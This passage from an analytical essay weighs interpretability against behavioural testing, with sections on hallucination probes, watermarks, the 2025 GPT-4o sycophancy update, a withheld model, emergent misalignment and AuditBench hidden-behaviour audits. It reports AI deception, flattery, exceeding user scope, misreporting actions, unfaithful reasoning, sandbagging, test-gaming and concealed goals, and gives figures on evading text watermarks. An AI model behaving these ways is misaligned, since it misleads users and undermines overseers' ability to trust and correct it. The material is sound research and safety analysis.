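A detector is most useful for questions its developer didn't anticipate, and the 2024 probe did badly on those. Obeso and colleagues' result on mathematics is encouraging, but newer studies have had mixed results.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained hallucination detectors on individual neurons in five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It trained each detector on one of six fields of knowledge and tested it on all six. In every model, detectors did worse outside their own field, and the study concludes that different fields involve different sets of neurons. If so, a detector trained on law might miss invented drug doses.

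*Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Like the probes that worked across models, these read a second model's activations. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue, and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. The training data contained no dialogue, which may explain the lower AUC for dialogue, but it did contain summaries.

The kind of falsehood matters as well as the topic. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, and those trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. But they failed to detect false statements that the model made to agree with a user. Training on all the kinds together fixed this, which shows that the model's activations contained the necessary information, but a developer still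 has to know which kinds to include.

A detector that ranks statements well still needs a sensible threshold, even if it uses only the model's outputs. *HalluScan* (2026) compared six detection methods on topics with error rates from 2.5% (common sense) to 93% (science). Thresholds set on the error-prone topics produced far too many alarms on common sense. A company that tuned its detector on hard science questions would annoy users who asked everyday ones.

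Some detectors may also score well without relying much on the activations. *PARALLAX* (2026) warns that many popular test sets contain superficial differences between the true and false examples. A detector could learn these differences instead, much as a word counter recognised concepts almost as well as the best probes on AxBench.

### How a model recognises a familiar name

A probe can flag an invented fact without anyone learning why the model invented it. Anthropic found part of the reason Claude 3.5 Haiku invents facts. A group of features that leads the model to decline to answer is active by default. When a question names someone the model has plenty of information about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress that group, and the model answers. When a question names "Michael Batkin", about whom it has no information, nothing suppresses the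 group, and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando et al. used sparse autoencoders to find similar features. Steering a model with these features could make it decline questions about people it had learned about, or invent facts about people it hadn't.

The mechanism fails when a name is familiar to the model but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that other people had written. The known-name features were weakly active, and when Anthropic's researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

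This is interpretability in the full sense, because a person can follow the explanation and use it to predict other mistakes. A chatbot should be especially likely to make up an answer when someone asks for an obscure detail about a well-known person or place, such as a famous museum's opening hours on a local holiday. Testers could write more questions of that kind. But the explanation is incomplete. The researchers often had to change the features by much more than their natural range, and activating the unknown-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. A developer would still have to show that monitoring these features catches more fabrications than an ordinary probe does.

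### Whether explanations help the reader

An explanation might help readers find false statements if software can't reliably mark them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 American adults. Participants answered difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. They first saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

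| Theta's answer | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the high overall agreement with wrong answers isn't typical.

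Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

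Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click. This difference may arise because more careful people click more. People who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question.

Explanations look more useful when the model is more accurate. If Theta were right nine times out of ten and people behaved the same way, they would answer correctly about 63% of the time when shown only its answer, 69% with sources added, 72% with an explanation added and 74% with both. Explanations would help overall by persuading people to accept right answers, but they would also make the occasional fabrication harder to notice. These figures are rough because people would probably treat an accurate model differently.

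None of this tests interpretability directly. Theta's explanations gave facts to support an answer and were not meant to describe how the model reached it. Highlighting doubtful words, which a probe could do, may work better. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only some ways of showing uncertainty helped people decide when to rely on a model.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

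Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning accurately showed how a model reached its answer, a reader could use it to spot guesses. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes how Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does. They gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. When a hint changes a model's answer, it must have influenced the model, so the written reasoning should mention it. The hints did change the models' answers, but the written reasoning often left them out.

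This test compares outputs and needs no activations. It works because the researchers planted the cause of the answer. Interpretability may have more to offer for ordinary answers, where the cause isn't known in advance. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers saw it represent the intermediate step that its written reasoning described. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint, it sometimes worked backwards from the suggested answer and invented steps that led to it.

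Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one, because the method shows only part of what the model computes. The method is also far too slow for a reader who wants to check a page.

### Detection without understanding

The probes need access to activations, but their developers don't have to understand those activations. The numbers in w don't show why a date looks doubtful, and people judge a probe by counting the errors it catches, as LeCun would judge any model. Supporters of testing can therefore count a good probe as a success for their view. But the probes are also evidence against the view that activations add nothing, because on long answers they did much better than comparing repeated outputs. They haven't done better than looking things up, and could hardly have done so in that experiment, because the web checker supplied the labels.

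Even if low stakes remove the need for interpretability, a probe may still be worth using, because it takes none of the user's time until it flags something. The illustrator with 20 pictures, by contrast, would have spent two minutes on a method that saved 95 seconds. A probe could reasonably check the year of the moon landing in a birthday poem. But false alarms would take up the user's time, and a short story full of invented people might trigger them constantly.

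The probes' scores are weaker evidence for interpretability than they seem, because they mainly support having access to a model rather than understanding it. Understanding would have to contribute something that labelled examples can't, most obviously reliability on unfamiliar topics. Researchers could test this by building one detector from the features for known names and another from labelled fabrications, then trying both on a subject that neither had covered. If the first stayed accurate and the second didn't, the developer would have a practical reason to find out how the model distinguishes familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones.

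## Whether interpretability helps against deliberate misinformation

Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a convincing photograph of a flooded polling station, then posts it on the morning of an election to keep voters at home. The picture is false, but the generator did what the user asked, so there is no fault inside the model for its developer to find and repair. When a chatbot invents a museum's opening time, by contrast, its developer can look for the cause in the model and try to fix it.

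Researchers call false content that someone makes or spreads on purpose disinformation. Voters need to know that the photograph isn't real, and election officials want to stop it spreading and find out who made it. Knowing which activations produced the water wouldn't help with any of this. Understanding the model could help earlier, if it let a developer recognise the request or build a generator that couldn't fulfil it. But the defences companies use most widely work on the finished content, or at the point when the software picks each word.

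### Signed records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, maintains a standard for attaching a record of origin to a file. It works roughly as follows:

1. The generator's software writes a record of facts about the picture, such as which tool made it and when.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if the picture does, and adds it to the record.
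3. It signs the record with a secret key that only the company holds.
4. Anyone can use a matching public key to check that the company signed the record, and recompute the hash to check that the picture is still the same.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that a picture's provenance record may not survive an upload, a change of format or a screenshot, all of which happen when people share pictures innocently. OpenAI offers a public tool that looks for its marks, but it draws no conclusion about where a picture came from when the tool finds none.

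A valid record also shows only who signed it. A real photograph of an old flood could carry a valid record from a camera and still be posted with a caption about today's election. Someone who wants a fake can use a generator that attaches no record. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that OpenAI's measures do nothing about pictures from less scrupulous sources.

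### Watermarks in pictures

A watermark is more likely than a signed record to survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture, though the record can hold more information. Google DeepMind's SynthID changes the pixels in ways that people can't see but a detector can. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to audio in July, alongside the signed records.

*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes its watermarking method as "post-hoc and model-independent". Software adds the watermark after the generator has finished, so the same method can work with many generators without anyone needing to know how they work.

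### How a text watermark biases the choice of words

Plain text has no pixels and can't carry a signed record, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. The software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a watermark makes that choice depend on a secret key instead. Google uses a method called SynthID-Text for Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude, according to claudefa.st, a guide to Anthropic's products. A simplified version has three steps:

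1. The software draws two candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities.
2. It combines the key with the preceding few tokens and each candidate to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1, which looks random to anyone without the key.
3. It writes the candidate with the higher score, or picks either one if they tie.

Two different candidates both score 0 only a quarter of the time, so the chosen token scores 1 three-quarters of the time. Text from any other source scores 1 half the time. If c is the chance that both draws give the same token, the expected share of 1s is

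s = ½ + ¼(1 − c)

In a passage of 200 tokens with c near 0, about 150 tokens would score 1. Other text would average 100, give or take about 7, so the difference would be clear. If the wording is so predictable that c is 0.8, the count falls to 110, which ordinary text reaches about 9% of the time. The real method compares more candidates over several rounds, but predictable wording weakens it too. Android Authority gives Anthropic's example of a sentence about Newton's *Principia*, where the only accurate next word is "Mathematica". The watermark is also weaker in computer code and in text that Claude has only proofread.

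Length matters just as much. A false notice that a polling station has closed might be 20 tokens long. Even with c at 0, about 15 of them would score 1, and ordinary text scores that high about 2% of the time. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the EU's voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's marking rules, exempts very short text from watermarking. Many social media posts are short enough to be exempt.

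Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports the results OpenAI published from tests of its own text watermark. The detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages when the company aimed to flag no more than 1% of other text by mistake. Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 reader comments of that length, 100 of them written by OpenAI's model. The detector would flag about 80 of those 100 and 9 of the rest, so about 90% of the flagged comments would be the model's. If someone changed a quarter of the words in the model's comments, the detector would catch only 17 of them, and about a third of its flags would be mistakes. In a scheme like the simplified one, changing a word also disturbs the scores of the words after it, which may explain the steep drop. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and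 detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

An investigator who found even a perfect watermark could identify the model but not the person who asked for the text. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude's watermark works only at the sampling stage, where the software picks tokens, and contains nothing about the customer or the request. This protects people's privacy. Voters can't check for the watermark because Anthropic, which marks text from newly launched models worldwide, currently lets only eligible organisations use its detector.

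### Detectors that need no mark

If the generator left no mark, a generated picture has to be identified from other traces. Detectors trained on large collections of real and generated pictures do this much better than unaided people, who classified only 61% of pictures correctly in one experiment. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026) cite that figure in *AI-Generated Images* and trained four detectors on 162,000 photographs and 209,000 fakes. Across 13 sets of pictures, the detectors averaged between 93.8 and 95.9 on the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect.

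Some results were much weaker than the averages. One detector scored 99.8 on photographs from the collection it had trained on, but only 74.8 on pictures from GLIDE, a generator that wasn't in its training data. Someone spreading disinformation can choose the generator, so the score on unfamiliar ones matters most. All the generators in the study are several versions behind today's. Bontcheva and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that detectors of this kind were not yet mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements, and made them optional.

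### Explaining the detector

A detector normally gives only a confidence score, but a fact-checker who has to convince the public that a photograph is fake would also like a reason. Providing that reason is the closest that interpretability research has come to everyday work against disinformation. Poletti and colleagues compared heat maps from 16 methods, each showing the regions that mattered to a detector, with the judgement of 100 people. The participants clicked on one or two points that seemed artificial in each fake picture they saw and wrote down why. The survey used 52 pictures in all.

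The researchers drew a circle around each click to make a map of where people had looked. They then measured its cosine similarity to each heat map:

S = Σ HᵢMᵢ / (√ΣHᵢ² × √ΣMᵢ²)

Hᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the people's map, and Mᵢ is its brightness in the heat map. S would be 1 if the maps were identical, and 0.25 if each map highlighted 100 equally bright pixels, 25 of which were in both.

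The researchers also sorted the clicks by the reason people gave. The best average similarity for any method and detector was 0.18 for unnaturally blurred backgrounds, 0.22 for nonsense writing, 0.25 for things that defy physics and 0.43 for famous people behaving oddly. It reached 0.47 when they combined all the reasons about visual quality. Unrelated maps can overlap by chance, so the lower figures mean there was very little agreement. The maps matched best on pictures without people, because participants concentrated on faces and hands when people were present.

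Poletti and colleagues infer that detectors rely on combinations of low-level image features and don't isolate the absurdities that people notice. In the fake flood, a voter might spot gibberish on the polling station's sign while the detector responds to the texture of the water. A heat map of the water would then do little to persuade the voter, even if the detector was right. Two of the methods also produced maps quite unlike the rest for the same detector, so the reason a fact-checker gave could depend on which method they used.

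The study measured whether explanations look plausible to people, and relied on earlier work for whether they accurately reflect what the detector used. An explanation can be plausible but inaccurate. For example, a map that always highlighted faces would look sensible whatever the detector had used. The study also didn't test whether seeing a map helps people tell real pictures from fake ones. More importantly, the maps explain the detector, which sorts pictures, and not the generator that made them. The study therefore supports interpretability for a classifier whose mistakes could discredit a genuine photograph. This is much closer to the traditional case for interpretability than to a case for understanding how a generator works.

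### What the law requires

The EU, China and California have all passed laws on marking AI-generated content.

| Law | In force from | Marks on the content | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems | Machine-readable marks in text, images, audio and video | Organisations must label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest |
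| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Visible labels, and hidden ones in the file's metadata | Platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn users about suspected AI content |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, after a 2025 amendment delayed it | Hidden marks in images, audio and video, with a visible label as an option | Large providers must offer a free detection tool |

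The EU's later date comes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers four extra months to mark the output of systems they had put on the market before 2 August. The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine for breaking the marking rule at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The EU's code of practice is the most technically detailed. Companies that sign it must normally mark pictures with both a digitally signed record and an invisible watermark, and the news-industry standards body IPTC says only C2PA currently meets the requirements for the record. A watermark is enough for free-form text. Signatories must also offer a way to check for their marks, measure its error rates on varied samples, and make their detection systems work together by 2 February 2027. The European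 Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

None of these duties requires understanding how a generator works internally. A company can comply with the EU code through disclosure and testing, by adding marks and counting how often its detector finds them. The code's glossary uses "interpretability" to mean breaking down error rates so that they are easier to read. The Omnibus also bans intimate fakes, and none of the safeguards it suggests is an interpretability method.

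China's measures come closest to identifying who made a fake. A provider may omit the visible label at a user's request, but must then keep a record of the user for at least six months. An investigator could get a name from that record, but not from studying the model.

Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that the European rules can improve accountability but can't address the wider threats to democracy alone. Labels depend on cooperation, and the person who faked the flood has good reason not to cooperate. A legal duty to understand the generator would also depend on cooperation, and would cost honest companies far more than labelling.

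### Removing a face or a symbol

Interpretability is more useful before an image is generated. A developer might try to prevent a generator from drawing a certain politician or an election authority's logo by suppressing the features for that concept. The experiments on Stable Diffusion had some success removing objects, styles and nudity, but they didn't test politicians or official logos, and attacks undid much of the object removal.

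Removing a concept from a model is also less effective against edited images than against images generated from scratch. Many of the Grok images started from photographs of real people, and users can still upload a photograph of a politician whose face has been removed from the model. The image of the flooded polling station is even harder to prevent this way, because water, a building and a sign are all harmless concepts. Removing floods from the model would stop a newspaper from using it to illustrate an article about climate change, and removing a politician would stop cartoonists from using it to mock that politician.

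### Tracing an output to training data

Researchers can estimate which training examples contributed most to an output. One method, the influence function, uses the approximation

influence of z on q ≈ g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training example and q is an output. g(z) is the direction in which training on z moves the model's weights, g(q) is the direction that would make q more likely, and H describes how sharply the training error curves around the finished model. A large positive value means that giving z more weight in training would probably have made the model more likely to produce q.

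In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied this to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They had to approximate H and search only part of the training data. In the larger models, the most influential texts tended to share the output's theme, while in smaller ones they often just shared its words. This is good evidence that tracing can reveal something about how a large model learns, but tracing doesn't identify a single source for each sentence.

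For the fake flood, tracing would at best lead to news photographs of real floods, whose photographers did nothing wrong. It could be more useful when someone plants false articles online so that chatbots will learn from them. A voter who asks about polling hours might then get the planted answer, which gives the developer a reason to find the source and remove it. But Grosse and colleagues didn't study planted disinformation, and there are simpler methods to try first. If the chatbot found the answer through a web search, it can show the link. If it learned the answer in training, searching the training data for the false hours may be enough.

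### Blocking requests by reading activations

The most practical of these ideas is a probe that reads the model's activations as it processes a request and stops the model if the request looks dangerous. It works like the probes for fabrications but is trained on harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computing power. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier one and refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. This is strong evidence that reading activations can reduce the computing power needed for blocking enough to make it practical in a popular product. At 100 million ordinary requests a day, however, the system would still refuse about 50,000.

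Anthropic built the system mainly to withhold help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where a request often reveals the danger by its subject. Disinformation is harder to recognise. A film-maker and a propagandist might both type "a flooded polling station, news photograph". The activations are a function of what the model receives, so

h(film-maker's request) = h(propagandist's request)

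and no probe can separate them, however well anyone understands the model. A probe can beat a filter that reads only the words when the request contains a clue that the filter misses, such as an indirect description of a real candidate. If the only difference is what the person plans to do with the picture, there is nothing in the activations to find.

The same limit applies to persuasive writing. In the persuasion experiments, an AI changed people's minds with ordinary arguments full of checkable claims, and a campaign volunteer could request the same arguments for honest reasons. A probe that detects fabrications might flag the false claims, but the person who asked for them would ignore the warning.

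Intentions are easier to see across many requests. Someone who asks for images of the same flood outside 200 named polling stations, all in districts that favour one party, is probably trying to keep that party's supporters from voting. A company can notice this by comparing requests from one account, without reading the model's activations. It can't do so if the person runs an open model on their own computer, where they can also switch off any probe that came with it.

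## Whether tests find the failures that matter

Companies test their generators before release, so most faults that reach users are ones that the tests missed or the company accepted. If tests regularly miss faults that matter, and examining the model's activations would have revealed them, testing is not enough even for an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI has described one missed fault in unusual detail.

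### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

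The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.2 higher. The honest reply still wins by 0.1 when either new signal is added alone, but loses by 0.1 when both are added, so testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem.

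OpenAI did test the combined model, and the checks disagreed:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality | Generally good |
| User trial | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testing | The impressions of experienced staff who talked to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

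OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a release, but these focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. No check before release specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and user trials over the experts.

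By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update had been fully live for roughly four days.

### A missing test or a misleading one

A test for sycophancy is easy to write. A tester can ask a factual question twice, mention the second time that the user believes a wrong answer, and count how often the model changes its answer. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. On this reading, the episode shows only that the process lacked one test.

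The user trial is harder to excuse in this way, because it measured something relevant and the result was still misleading. It measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like being flattered. A trial with ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Christiano's argument for correcting errors while a model is in use depends on a training signal that rewards better outputs, and users' approval was a poor signal here. OpenAI used that approval both to train the model and to evaluate it, so the evaluation was likely to repeat the mistake made in training.

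None of this shows that interpretability would have worked better. The people who came closest to noticing the fault did so by reading the model's replies. OpenAI could have tracked a persona vector for flattery, but anyone who had thought to track flattery could have written a test for it instead. Examining the model's activations would have had a clear advantage only if it had revealed the change to someone who wasn't looking for flattery.

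Correcting the model after release did work, because OpenAI noticed the fault within days and could return to an earlier version. Whether four days was fast enough depends on what people did with the answers. A user who was told a mediocre birthday poem was brilliant lost nothing, but one who quit a job because the chatbot encouraged it may not have been able to get it back.

### A model that OpenAI held back

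In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI had called the model state-of-the-art in areas such as software engineering and science. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting what it had done.

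OpenAI changed both which tests it ran and how it used them. In May 2025, it said it used evaluations of deception mainly to track progress, not to block a launch directly. It then promised to treat problems with deception, fabrication and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, combines such tests with close monitoring of models in internal use.

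This is good evidence for the testing view. The reported reasons all concern how the model behaved, and OpenAI acted on them before any customer could use it. But we can't tell from this case how many other faults the tests missed. The faults they caught also matter most when a model carries out tasks for people, and less in a poem generator, which might only write an extra verse if it goes beyond its instructions.

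In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) welcomes the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for making it. Even an excellent test protects users only if someone acts on the result. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update despite a warning from its own testers.

### Right once and right every time

A test that tries each question only once can make a model look too reliable, even if it covers the right skill. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers kept a group only if at least three of four people solved the original.

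Each model tried every question six times. The strictest score for a group is

S = [C(c₁, 4) × C(c₂, 4) × C(c₃, 4) × C(c₄, 4)] / C(6, 4)⁴

c₁ to c₄ are the numbers of correct answers to the four questions, and C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of c correct answers. S estimates the chance that 16 answers, four to each question, are all correct. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly six times out of six and the fourth five times out of six. It has answered 23 of 24 correctly, or 96%, but its score for the group is only a third, because C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) is 5/15.

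The table shows five of the 18 models:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 25.6% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the strictest score. This figure doesn't measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models got on a single try.

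Some failures were consistent and others were intermittent. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on every try, it would get all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time. It did so much more often because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. A tester can find such an error by asking the question once, but a user can't fix it by asking again. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, was less consistent, so a second attempt helped more and a single test was more likely to miss a fault. Across all the models, each kind of failure accounted for about half of the shortfall.

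Testing a model on one question also reveals little about how it will answer close variants. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a group of four, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A developer who had tested only the other three would have had no reason to suspect this failure.

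A model used to check pictures may also misread them. Kelly and colleagues left out image generation, but 316 of their questions included a picture, and mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Miscounting objects alone caused 23%. A developer who used one of these models to count the candles on generated cakes would be relying on one of its weaker skills. Extra reasoning helps little with visual tasks. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its strictest score fell by 42.4 points on maths and symbols but by only 3.1 on vision.

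All of these findings came from examining outputs, so they are evidence against careless testing more than against testing itself. They don't explain why one variant defeats 15 models when three similar ones don't, and knowing the mechanism might help explain that.

### A feature that rose before the scores did

OpenAI researchers found a case in which a model's activations showed signs of trouble before a behavioural test did. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studies models that become malicious in general after being fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples. After GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, its suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank.

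They looked for the cause as follows:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with a list of 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations.
2. They gave 44 prompts to the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and picked out 1,000 features whose average activity had risen strongly.
3. They steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that controlled its malicious behaviour most strongly.
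4. They read the texts that activated those ten most, to work out what each one represented.

The most influential feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed the malice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found comparable features in four open models. Steering with single features made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time and brought misbehaving ones almost back to normal.

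Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, always 6,000 in total. Malicious answers appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the score for malicious behaviour was still 0%. A developer watching the feature would have had a reason to inspect the training data before the test detected any malicious behaviour.

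The 0% may mean that the model misbehaved too rarely for a test of only 44 prompts to detect. If failures depend on the prompt, 44 clean results show only that the failure rate is below about 7%. Or the model may not have been misbehaving at all, in which case the test was right and the feature was an early sign of what more bad data would do. The feature would be useful in either case, but testing would have missed a failure only in the first.

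The same feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored 0% on the main test. That test was too narrow to detect the problem, but other behavioural tests showed, without using activations, that the model had become more deceptive.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy search. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a second model could reliably detect it, and the fine-tuning was short. Their method also used prompts they knew would bring it out. When they ranked features using only the training examples, the toxic persona was still among the top 100, which suggests that someone with no prior suspicion could have found it. But they don't know whether the next step, showing which features cause harm, would work for someone who didn't know what harm to look for. They also didn't test whether any feature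 would have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Researchers can compare tests and interpretability more directly by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, four teams investigated a model that secretly pursued high scores from its training process. The teams didn't know what the fault was, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. The paper also cites another exercise in which investigators with access only to outputs couldn't identify models that were deliberately underperforming. A handful of teams is too few to establish how much each tool contributes, and no team can repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

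AuditBench gets round this by using an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to a model and usually had one other tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

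| Tool, in addition to ordinary conversation | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A helper writes many passages for the model to continue as plain text | No | 58.0% |
| A helper sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| A helper writes many openings that the model must use to begin its answer | No | 51.6% |
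| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only outputs. The five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, these five tools did slightly worse than conversation alone. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

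Sparse autoencoder features helped the agent uncover one behaviour, but two of the output-based tools helped more. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent uncovered the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects and succeeded 8 times. It succeeded 15 times with each of the two output-based tools.

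Flattery was one of the behaviours the agent reliably found just by talking to the model. This supports the view that OpenAI lacked a suitable test in April 2025, since an investigator with no special access could notice flattery without being told to look for it. However, the agent knew that each model had a hidden behaviour, and it had ten guesses, whereas OpenAI's testers had to decide whether anything was wrong.

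Both kinds of tool may do better or worse on real faults than on planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they planted each behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces in the activations than a fault that develops gradually. A model may also act differently when it detects a test, and other researchers have trained models to do this in order to study it.

### When looking inside misleads

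The honesty result shows that access to activations can hinder an investigation as well as help it. Steering the models towards honesty, which was supposed to make them reveal their secrets, often made them admit to faults they didn't have. The agent then investigated these false confessions and had less time for questions that would have worked. A company's safety team could likewise lose time investigating a fault that doesn't exist because its own tool produced a false report.

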